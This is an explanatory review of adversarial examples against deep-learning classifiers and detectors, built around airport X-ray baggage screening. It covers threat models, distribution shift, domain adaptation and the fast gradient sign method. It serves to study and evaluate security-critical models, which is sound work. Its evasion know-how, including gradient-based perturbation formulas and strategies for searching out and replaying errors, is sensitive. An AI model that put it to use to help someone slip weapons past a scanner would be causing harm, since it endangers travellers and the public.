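# Adversarial examples in safety-critical deep learning and the threat models behind them

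## Classifiers, crafted inputs and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs with an added pattern too faint for a person to notice, which changes the answer that image-recognition software gives. Spammers who misspell words to get a message past a mail filter do much the same thing, and did so years before these photographs appeared. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), counts more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. The interest is partly practical, because models of this kind help to steer cars, screen baggage, catch malicious software and read medical scans, where a wrong answer can hurt someone.

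### What the models compute

A computer stores an X-ray image of a bag with a knife in it as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A *classifier* turns that list into a score for each label in a fixed set, here perhaps "prohibited item" and "clear", and outputs the label with the highest score. With only two labels, one score and a threshold are enough. The machine raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold and otherwise lets the bag through.

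An *object detector* also reports where things are. It outputs a set of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "knife, 0.91" or "bottle, 0.84". A detector can therefore fail in more ways than a classifier. It can miss the knife, mislabel it, or report a knife that does not exist. Vassilev and colleagues note that a detector is also harder to fool on purpose, because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes.

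Both kinds of model contain weights, which are adjustable numbers that developers set by training on labelled images. The *loss* measures how wrong the model is on one image. A common choice is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "prohibited item" a probability of 0.9 for our bag, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over the training images.

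Training uses the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, to repeatedly adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The loss also depends on the input pixels, so an attacker who has the model can hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the pixels instead, and change the pixels in the direction that increases the loss.

*Test error* is the share of images that a model gets wrong in a labelled set kept out of training. People use it to predict how well the model will do in use. This prediction assumes that the training images, the test images and the images the model classifies in use are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution, as *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains. The assumption fails when, for example, a passenger packs a bag to beat a baggage scanner.

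*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how badly a classifier can fail on crafted inputs. One small network in the paper read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. Crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. The harmful changes are so rare that random sampling around an image will hardly ever find one, but a search that uses the gradient finds them reliably.

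### Two definitions

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for a correctly classified image altered by a change too small to see, which makes the network misclassify it. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r (by Euclidean length) such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The term is still used in this narrow sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one.

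Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition from Goodfellow and others, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model fail. The input need not be a modified version of an existing one, and if it is, the change can be any size.

NIST's glossary definition falls somewhere in between. It covers any modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, without limiting the size of the modification or mentioning intent. Elsewhere in the same document, Vassilev and colleagues lean towards the narrow sense and describe samples that stay similar to the original.

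The choice matters because the narrow definition excludes much of what attackers do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how, around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it, and later added random noise to defeat software that could. The spammers made these images from scratch rather than altering originals that the filters had handled correctly.

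The threat model also changes which defences look good. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, a network hardened against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which nobody had broken within that limit. When they ignored the limit and altered background pixels freely, leaving the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a random line across the image and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

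The narrow definition has one advantage, which is easy grading. If a change is small enough, the changed image must have the same correct label as the original, so a computer can score thousands of attacks without a human judge. Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped set up the small-change problem, which the paper describes as a toy problem chosen in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions had not carried over. The broad definition suits security questions better, so from here on "adversarial example" has the broad meaning, and "perturbation" means a change to an existing input.

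### From spam filters to neural networks

Under the broad definition, the history of adversarial examples starts well before 2013. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the filter's owner picks a classifier and the spammer then edits messages to get past it. Every edit costs the spammer something, since a message with too many changes no longer sells anything. The spammer's best plan is to find the lowest-cost set of edits that gets a spam message classified as legitimate, and to make them only if they cost less than the message is worth. The paper also explains that methods for data that drift over time do not solve the problem, because they do not let the changes in the data depend on the classifier.

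Dalvi's spammer knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and considered a weaker spammer, who can send messages to the filter and see which ones it blocks. They studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature (such as the presence of a word) and compare the total with a threshold. They proved that a spammer who starts with one blocked message and one that gets through can find a message that evades the filter with at most twice the smallest possible number of word changes. The number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

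Nonlinear classifiers can also be evaded, though some researchers hoped they would hold up better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on just 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear classifier. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy was too simple for such a model, and that a system that survives a weak attack may still fall to a strong one. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, describes a stronger attack that followed the gradient of the classifier's own score and evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov were also part of that team.

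Szegedy's group arrived at nearly the same method while trying to see what a deep network had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network classify one kind of object as another, and expected to see the shape or the background change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. That result made the subject famous, and many readers took it for a defect of deep networks in particular. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, as people who worked on spam filtering would have expected.

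In all of these attacks, the attacker edits a message or an image after training and leaves the model unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues call this *evasion* and separate it from *poisoning*, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by planting bad examples in the training data. At an airport, evasion means packing a bag in a certain way, and poisoning would mean slipping mislabelled X-ray images into the manufacturer's training data. Backdoor attacks need both kinds of access, because the attacker first trains the model to react to some mark, such as a sticker, and later shows it the mark. Adversarial examples belong to evasion, which requires much less access than poisoning, since any passenger can pack a bag.

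### Threat models: goal and knowledge

Whether an attack matters depends on who could carry it out. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, how many tries the attacker gets, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Serban and colleagues caution that this attacker is hypothetical, and that a threat model can be clear without describing anyone in the real world.

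An attacker can aim for one specific error or for any error. These goals are the same with our two-label classifier, because the only way to be wrong about a bag with a knife is to call it clear. They differ with a detector, which might report the knife as a pair of scissors. An experiment would count that as an error, but the alarm would still sound and the smuggler would gain nothing. Most authors call attacks that aim at a specific error "targeted" and the rest "untargeted", but Biggio and Roli reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users and call attacks that aim at a specific error "error-specific". NIST's taxonomy uses "targeted" in both senses. In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker chooses which wrong label the model outputs, and in a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker chooses the victims.

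Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they target. In NIST's terms, a *white-box* attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. A *black-box* attacker knows next to nothing about it and may only be able to send inputs and read the answers. *Gray-box* covers the many cases in between. Few systems will ever face a white-box attacker, but researchers run white-box tests to find the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone who wants to fool a baggage scanner, for example, knows that it takes X-ray images and looks for weapons, and can guess fairly well what its training images showed.

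The most important distinction in this range is whether the attacker has the weights, because the attacker cannot compute the model's gradients without them. Here, "white-box" means that the attacker has the architecture and the weights, and "black-box" means that the attacker lacks the weights and works from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. Some of NIST's gray-box cases are therefore black-box under these definitions.

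### Freedom to change the input

Most experiments limit the attacker with a single number, the *perturbation budget* ε, which is the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. Three measures are common: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any one pixel. None of them matches human eyesight very well. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Few people would notice this shift, but for most images it is a large change by any of these measures.

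An attacker does better to use the whole perturbation budget and push the score as far past the threshold as possible. As Biggio and colleagues observed, a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the threshold by moving the threshold a little. For the same reason, Biggio and Roli want researchers to report how accuracy falls as ε grows, and they call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be perturbed as little as possible.

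A budget is only one way to describe what an attacker may do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five levels of freedom an attacker might have and looked for a realistic scenario for each.

| Degree of freedom | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change an input picked at random, so slightly that no person can tell it from the original | They found no realistic case; in the laboratory, a photograph with invisible noise |
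| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match so that copyright software misses it |
| Non-suspicious input | Present anything that looks real to a person | People on a banned list disguise their faces to pass a camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Build anything that carries a certain payload | A malware author writes any program that still does its damage |
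| Unconstrained input | Present anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Which row applies depends on who else is watching. If there are no guards, people on the banned list can wear anything in front of the camera, so their attack is unconstrained. Our passenger has to bring the knife, which is a content constraint. If an officer also looks at the X-ray image, the bag must look innocent too. The passenger has no original image to stay close to under either constraint. Attackers who can change only objects, and not the image file, face a separate restriction because their changes must still work after the camera or scanner captures them.

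The paper's most pointed result is that it found no case for the first row, because more than fifty papers on defences had used rules close to that row, with a random starting image and a small ε. The evidence is limited. The search for scenarios dates from 2018, and the paper calls its own examples sketches and allows that a realistic case may turn up. It also grants that subtlety can help an attacker, who may go unnoticed for longer or find it easier to deny the attack. But it disputes that an attacker needs subtlety, since someone who fails with an invisible change can then try a visible one.

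The usual score in those papers is the share of test images x, with correct label y, for which f(x + δ) ≠ y, where δ is the most harmful change the attacker can find within ε. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary test error. Gilmer and colleagues call the corresponding strategy the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets the image wrong anyway. Many defences lower the score at the chosen ε but raise it at zero, which makes this attack more likely to work. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors here. He thinks how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it matters more than how many errors exist, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers turn up. For one hardened model he cites, the trade-off was worthwhile only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

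### Tries, turns and the single crafted input

An attacker who can send inputs to the live system and see its outputs can improve the attack step by step. NIST lists this "query access" as a separate capability, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries may be trivial on a commercial image service, but an attacker whose bag will be searched after the first failed attempt cannot make them. Gilmer and colleagues note that even a social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload.

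The order of moves matters just as much. If the attacker goes first, the defender can collect the attacks and train a new model on them. A defender who goes first needs a model that can withstand later attacks, including an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Several proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples worked well on existing attacks, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then got past ten of them with new attacks designed against those methods. In spam filtering, attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other indefinitely, but Dalvi and colleagues mostly analysed a single round, with one move for each side.

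The passenger with the knife fits one combination of these parts, which can be called the *single crafted input*. The attacker wants the software to make one specific error, which is to miss the knife. The defender moves first, so the model is already in place. The attacker prepares one input and presents it once, without rehearsing on the live system. The attacker's knowledge and freedom can still vary, but without rehearsal they must either have the weights or design the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Vassilev and colleagues note that a transfer attack can work with no queries to the target.

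How much a given success rate helps an attacker also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works 10% of the time, an attacker who gets ten independent tries with no penalty for failing has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The passenger with a knife in their bag gets only one try and has a 90% chance of setting off the alarm.

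## Staged bags and passengers' bags: distribution shift, domain adaptation and attack

A baggage scanner can miss a knife even when nobody has tried to fool it, because its software may have learned from bags that differ from the ones passengers bring to the airport. *Distribution shift* is any such difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Attacks and distribution shift both break the assumption that training images and later images come from the same distribution, which can make a single remedy for both seem plausible. A Duke University project for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints at American airports, had to deal with distribution shift, and its remedy illustrates what such methods need in order to work.

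### Learning from staged bags

Developers need X-ray images of weapons in bags, with a box drawn around each weapon, to train a detector, but checkpoints supply very few. Liang, Sigman and colleagues (2019) report in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* that the TSA found 4,239 firearms in carry-on bags in 2018, or about one for every 200,000 passengers. The Duke team therefore worked with two scanner manufacturers, Smiths Detection and Rapiscan, to pack weapons into bags and scan them.

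*Automatic threat recognition of prohibited items at aviation checkpoints with x-ray imaging*, by Liang, Heilmann and colleagues, describes the work on the Smiths scanner, which takes four views of each bag. Staff hid 37 handguns, 92 pocket knives and 20 other sharp objects in about 100 bags filled with typical luggage. They moved the weapons from bag to bag and changed the clutter around them, producing 2,022 scans of guns and 2,056 of sharp objects. The team also had unlabelled scans of real passengers' bags, taken over several days at airport checkpoints and known in the field as the *stream of commerce*. They assumed that these bags contained no weapons.

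The Rapiscan work added blunt weapons and bottles of liquid. Packing, scanning and labelling took more than 400 hours and produced 13,786 images. The packers also tried some imaginative hiding places to imitate people with bad intentions.

All the detectors in the project start with a convolutional neural network, which turns an image into a *feature map*, a grid of numbers describing what is at each place. One design, Faster R-CNN, then proposes regions that might hold an object, and in a second stage labels each region and adjusts its box. Another design, SSD, does both in one pass. The developers took weights that others had trained on ordinary photographs and continued the training on X-ray images, which is called *fine-tuning*.

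The usual score for a detector is *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real objects that it finds. A box is right if it has the correct label and overlaps the true box enough. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the alarm threshold moves, and mAP is its mean over all classes, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Liang and colleagues obtained the following results on the Rapiscan images, scoring each view separately.

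| Detector and network | Seconds per scan | mAP | Sharp objects | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, Inception V2 | 0.042 | 75.2 | 40.8 | 75.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.222 | 91.7 | 76.6 | 94.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 0.254 | 92.4 | 78.6 | 94.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception ResNet V2 | 0.812 | 94.1 | 81.8 | 96.2 |

Knives are harder to find than guns because they are thin, and a blade seen edge-on nearly disappears. A second view helps. The ResNet-152 version's score on sharp objects rose from 78.6 to 93.5 when the team counted a knife as found if the detector found it in either view.

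The Smiths team also ran a test closer to airport use, with 1,300 scans of firearms, 260 of pocket knives and 15,000 of passengers' bags. Using all four views, the detector found 95.5% of the bags with firearms while raising a false alarm on 1% of passengers' bags. For sharp objects, it found 94.0% with a false alarm rate of 3%. The TSA hoped that officers would eventually look at an image only after an alarm, or that the system would need no officers at all.

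These are good results, but the false-alarm rates come from passengers' bags and the detection rates from bags that the project's own staff packed, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector finds a weapon that a passenger has packed. The mAP scores have a related weakness. In the Smiths work, Liang and colleagues randomly split the scans into training and test sets. The 37 guns appeared in more than 50 scans each on average, so almost every gun in the test set must have appeared in the training set too.

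### Matching the backgrounds

Passengers' bags are plentiful and easy to scan. In *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats*, Sigman, Spell and colleagues (2020) wanted to use these scans to reduce false alarms. The obvious way is to add them to the training set, labeled as containing no weapons.

When the team tried this, the detector raised no false alarms on the passengers' bags in the test set, an implausibly good result. Every staged image contained a weapon and no passenger's image was supposed to, so the network could reduce its loss by recognising where an image came from. The team suspected that the source was revealed by noise at the edges of the images, traces of the individual laboratory scanners, or the close spacing of bags on a real conveyor belt. A detector that has learned this shortcut will miss guns in bags at an airport.

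This casts some doubt on the earlier false-alarm rates. The Smiths team described its passengers' scans as negative examples for both training and testing. If the detector in the bag-level test learned from such scans without correction, the same shortcut may explain part of its 1% false-alarm rate, and tests on the staged bags would not have revealed it.

*Domain adaptation* covers methods that use samples from a new setting to make a model trained elsewhere work there. A common approach is to make the features of the two sets of images statistically alike, so that p_S(h) = p_T(h), where h stands for the features, S for the source (staged bags) and T for the target (passengers' bags). That would be a mistake here, because it would push the features of a bag with a gun towards those of a bag without one. Sigman and colleagues instead wrote the target distribution as a weighted sum over the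 classes c:

p_T(h) = Σ p_S(h | c) · p_T(c)

If passengers carry no weapons, then p_T(c) is 1 for background and 0 for every kind of weapon, and the sum reduces to p_T(h) = p_S(h | background). The method therefore has to match only the backgrounds, and can leave the weapons alone. It works as follows:

1. The network computes a feature map for staged and passengers' images alike, and Faster R-CNN proposes regions in each.
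2. The ordinary detection loss rewards the network for finding the labelled weapons in staged bags and penalises any detection in a passenger's bag.
3. A small classifier called a *domain discriminator* receives the features of one proposed region at a time and predicts whether the region came from a staged bag or a passenger's bag. From the staged bags it receives only regions that barely touch a weapon, with an overlap below 0.01 (the shared area divided by the combined area).
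4. A second discriminator makes the same prediction for each point of the feature map, after the method has masked out the points inside the weapons' boxes.
5. Training adjusts the discriminators to predict the source better, and adjusts the main network in the opposite direction, so that its features give away less about the source.
6. A further penalty applies when the two discriminators disagree about the same image.

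Papers on domain adaptation call step 5 "adversarial" because the discriminators and the main network are trained on opposing objectives. But the developer controls both, and no attacker is involved. Step 5 also differs from *adversarial training* as a defence, in which developers train a model on attacks generated against it.

The team tested the method on data from two manufacturers, including more than 35,000 images of passengers' bags from one and more than 70,000 from the other. It brought small gains on staged bags. The score for guns rose from 93.1 to 95.5 on the first dataset, and the score for knives rose from 89.4 to 91.4 on the second. The score for liquids on the first dataset fell from 98.0 to 97.8. The method was meant to reduce false alarms on passengers' bags, but Sigman and colleagues withheld those results for national security reasons. Outsiders can therefore see that the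 method does little harm on staged bags, but not how well it reduces false alarms on passengers' bags.

The assumption that passengers carry no weapons is reasonable for guns, because officers rarely find them. It is probably less safe for bottles of liquid, which people often forget in their bags. The assumption also limits what the detector can learn from passengers' scans, which show what clothes, chargers and shoes look like at a real checkpoint but not how a smuggler hides a knife. For that, the detector still depends on the imagination of the people who staged the bags.

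### A different scanner

Distribution shift can also come from a change of scanner. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues at Durham University trained detectors on images from one manufacturer's scanner and tested them on images from another's. The datasets were images of cabin baggage from a Smiths scanner and images of bags at metro stations from a Nuctech scanner.

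Faster R-CNN transferred well between scanners. Trained on the Smiths images and tested on the Nuctech images, it had an mAP of 85 for firearms and knives, against 86 when trained on Nuctech images. Trained on Nuctech and tested on Smiths, it reached 91, while RetinaNet reached only 76, mostly because it missed knives. The Durham team did no domain adaptation, so a change of scanner seems to be a fairly mild shift for some detectors.

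The study also has an "adversarial" dataset, though not in the field's usual sense. To test for false alarms, the team placed harmless L-shaped metal brackets, which look like guns on an X-ray, in bags. They took 200 images of these bags and 200 of bags with real weapons. The best detector trained on the Smiths images raised false alarms on 11.5% of the bags with brackets and on none of the ordinary test images. Under the broad definition, the brackets are adversarial examples of a kind, because they were meant to confuse a detector. But they weren't designed against a particular model, and they cause false alarms, which could help someone slow down a checkpoint but wouldn't help a passenger get a knife through.

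In the same test, the detector found only 81% of real weapons, down from 99.9% on the ordinary test images. The brackets cannot explain the drop, because the bags with real weapons contained none. A likelier cause is that these images came from a third manufacturer's scanner. If so, changing scanners is not always so harmless. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, still list differences between scanners among the field's open problems. One of the six public datasets they used, EDS, contains images from three scanners so that researchers can measure the effect.

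### Three error rates

To express the difference between shift and attack in symbols, let f be the detector, x an image and y its correct label. Let L be 1 if the detector is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let E be the average. P is the distribution of the training images, Q is a new distribution, and A(x) is the set of changed versions of x that an attacker may produce.

| Quantity | Formula | For the baggage detector |
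|---|---|---|
| Expected error on the training distribution | E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P | Errors on new staged bags |
| Expected error on a new distribution | E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q | Errors on passengers' bags, or with another scanner |
| Expected worst-case error within a set of allowed changes | E[max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in A(x)], with (x, y) drawn from P | Errors on staged bags after an attacker has changed each one in the most harmful way allowed |

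Ordinary test error estimates the first quantity, and domain adaptation tries to reduce the second. The method of Sigman and colleagues needed tens of thousands of images of passengers' bags, because a discriminator needs many samples from each of two distributions to compare them. It also relies on next month's passengers packing roughly as last month's did, which is reasonable because passengers do not pack with the detector in mind.

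A single crafted input meets neither condition. The attacker chooses it after the developers have finalized the model, so they can't collect it beforehand, and one bag would provide very little information about a distribution anyway. The choice also depends on f. If the developers retrain the detector, the attacker can choose a different bag, and the samples they adapted to are out of date. Dalvi and colleagues had already objected on the same grounds to treating spam as data that merely drift. Adaptation can help later, if many attackers copy the same trick and the defender collects enough examples.

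Even the third quantity understates some attacks. As Goodfellow (2019) notes in *A Research Agenda*, it takes the worst case only over changes to the starting image x, which is still drawn at random. An attacker who can also choose x has an easier task.

Suppose a detector misses 4% of bags that contain a knife. If smugglers pack without knowing anything about the detector, about 4 in 100 will get through. Now suppose one smuggler can find out which bags it misses, perhaps by testing them on an identical machine. Finding one takes 25 tries on average, and every bag this smuggler then brings to the airport gets through, even though the detector and its test error are unchanged. Halving the miss rate to 2% would halve the number of uninformed smugglers who get through, but the informed smuggler would still succeed every time, after an average of 50 tries instead of 25. The advantage comes entirely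 from testing bags in advance. Without an identical machine or some substitute for it, the passenger with a single crafted input has only a 4% chance of getting past the original detector.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers had chosen in much this way, keeping only those that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did hardly better than guessing on the set. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary test images came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. An attacker who picks errors with one model may therefore find that a better model does not share them.

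### Chosen changes and random changes

An attacker who cannot choose the bag may still be able to change the image. Suppose that a detector computes a linear score from 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and that each input may change by 0.05 in either direction.

An attacker who knows the weights raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change then raises the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, which is about 32 times less. The gap widens with more inputs, because the attacker's total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random total grows only with its square root.

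Suppose the score must move by 1 to turn an alarm into a pass. The attacker needs to change only 200 of the 1,000 inputs, while random changes to all of them would succeed about once in seven billion attempts.

If a new scanner makes every pixel brighter by 0.05, the score changes by 0.05 times the sum of the weights. That is zero if the positive and negative weights cancel out, and 5 if all the weights are positive. A natural shift can therefore do as much damage as an attack, but only if the signs of the pixel changes happen to match the signs of the weights, whereas an attacker chooses them to match.

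### Errors under random noise

The example also shows that if random noise causes errors, much smaller harmful changes exist. Suppose random changes of 0.05 push the score across the threshold 1% of the time. A normal distribution exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the threshold must be about 2.33 × 0.16, or 0.37, away. An attacker can cover that distance by changing each input by 0.0037.

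Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this observation into a challenge to the separation between attacks and ordinary errors. If a linear classifier makes errors at a rate μ under normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ per input, its nearest error lies at a distance of

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and noise of this strength typically moves it a distance of 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than the noisy images that revealed it.

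Neural networks are not linear, so the team measured the nearest errors it could find for several image classifiers. Most were about as far away as the formula predicts. The main exception was an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted. The team concluded that how often a network fails under noise is enough to explain why small harmful perturbations exist.

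They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier. For noisy versions of an image, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate under that noise. This limit rises slowly as the error rate falls. With σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the limit from 0.23 to about 0.48.

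This result links the existence of nearby errors to errors under noise, but it does not mean the nearby errors are easy to find, as the random changes in the example show. Noise is also only one kind of shift. Adversarial training made networks better on noisy and blurred images but worse on images with fog or low contrast, which tests on noise alone would have missed. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

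### Does robustness carry over to natural shifts?

Fog and noise that a program adds to a photograph are still artificial. Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to such changes also helps with photographs from a different source. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, including new test sets that other researchers had collected and labelled.

A more accurate model usually does better everywhere, so the team first had to remove that effect. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones. *Effective robustness* is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

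ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the old test set and acc₂ on the new one. On ImageNetV2, a test set that repeats the collection of the original one, the correlation between robustness to small adversarial perturbations and effective robustness was −0.05, which is practically none. For noise, blur and similar corruptions it was 0.24.

One exception was that models with adversarial training gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one such test, but they had lost so much accuracy overall that comparable ordinary models still did better on the same frames. One model with adversarial training did gain accuracy, by 5.7 points, on a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Training on much larger and more varied collections of images was the only measure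 that helped with several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. On ImageNetV2 it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best.

Later work mostly agrees that robustness to distribution shift and robustness to attack are different. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models during fine-tuning, the procedure the Duke team used. On one set of photographs, accuracy rose quickly to about 90%, while the share of images still classified correctly under a small white-box attack rose to about 25% and then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on images in a different style, such as sketches after training on photographs, rose and then levelled off, much as ordinary accuracy did. Li and colleagues recommend that developers consider the two kinds of robustness separately. Their models classified photographs and had no defences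 against attack, so the figures do not transfer directly to baggage detectors. Still, a team that fine-tunes a detector and watches only its accuracy on new scanners could fail to notice that the detector is becoming easier to attack.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, give a more mixed answer. They study a linear classifier with two features. One always indicates the correct label, like the shape of a gun. The other matches the label in most of the training data but not in general, like the traces of a laboratory scanner. They train one classifier, perturb the training data with an attack on it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. If the misleading feature matches the label only moderately often, perturbations that limit the largest change to any input make the second classifier rely on that feature less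 and cope better with a shift. If it almost always matches the label, the perturbations help only when the reliable feature is easier to learn, and can otherwise make the classifier cope worse.

The evidence comes from theory and synthetic data, but the Duke team's problem resembles the case where training on perturbed images does harm. In the team's mixed training set, the source of an image predicted its label perfectly, and the network learned to recognise the source very easily. Such training might well have strengthened the shortcut that Sigman and colleagues wanted to remove.

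A distribution shift can also reduce robustness to attack. The benchmark *OODRobustBench* (2023) covers 706 models trained to resist small perturbations. When the images came from a different distribution, the models' robustness fell by 18% to 31% on average, depending on the dataset and how the attack measured the size of its changes. A defence that works on staged bags could therefore be weaker on passengers' bags, even against the same attack.

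### Replaying one error

All these comparisons average over many images, but an attacker needs only one error they can repeat. Goodfellow describes two ways of breaking the usual assumptions about test data. Images may come from a different distribution, as in most research on attacks, or they may depend on one another, as when an attacker tries images until one causes an error and then submits that image repeatedly.

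With an error rate of r, the search takes 1/r tries on average. Over m tries the attacker's rate of success is then about

(m − 1/r) / m

An attacker needs about 50 tries to find the first error in a classifier that gets 2% of images wrong. If the attacker has 10,000 tries in all, nearly all of the remaining 9,950 succeed, a success rate of about 99.5%. To hold that rate to 5%, the developers would have to reduce the classifier's error rate to about one in 10,000. Goodfellow disagrees with Gilmer and colleagues because a lower test error only makes the search longer. Adversarial training does not help against this attack either.

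The calculation assumes that failed tries have no consequences for the attacker. But in Goodfellow's own example, a person wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system while a guard looks on, and someone who keeps coming back with new glasses is likely to be arrested. If the system is on sale, though, the attacker can buy one, search for an error at home and arrive with glasses that work. The same goes for baggage scanners. If every lane runs the same model, an error that one smuggler finds can work for others at other airports.

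A bag is harder to replay than an image file, though, because its contents shift, it lies differently on the belt, and the detector has two or four views in which to find the knife. An error is worth repeating for an attacker only if it persists through these changes and across all the views.

Goodfellow's proposed remedy is a model that keeps changing after deployment. His toy example is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to classify the same one twice. An attacker can respond by adding a little noise to each copy of an input, and an attacker who has the model can collect many different misclassified inputs in advance and use each one once.

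## Image classifiers whose weights the attacker knows

Most research on adversarial examples uses a photo classifier and an attacker who has its weights. The attacker may change each pixel value in a correctly classified photograph by at most ε. This attacker is much stronger than our airport passenger, who normally has neither the weights nor control over individual pixels.

### One step along the gradient

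A linear detector is easy to attack because the sign of each weight shows which way to move the matching input. A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but for very small changes the gradient plays the same role. Let L(x, y) be the loss on an image x with correct label y, and let g be its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

No δᵢ may exceed ε in either direction, so the sum is largest when δᵢ is +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever gᵢ is negative. This choice is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced:

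x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

If the approximation were exact, the loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The attack needs only one gradient. To make the classifier choose a particular wrong label t, the attacker subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of L(x, t) from x, which makes t more likely.

The paper's best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007 changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. That ε matches the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person.

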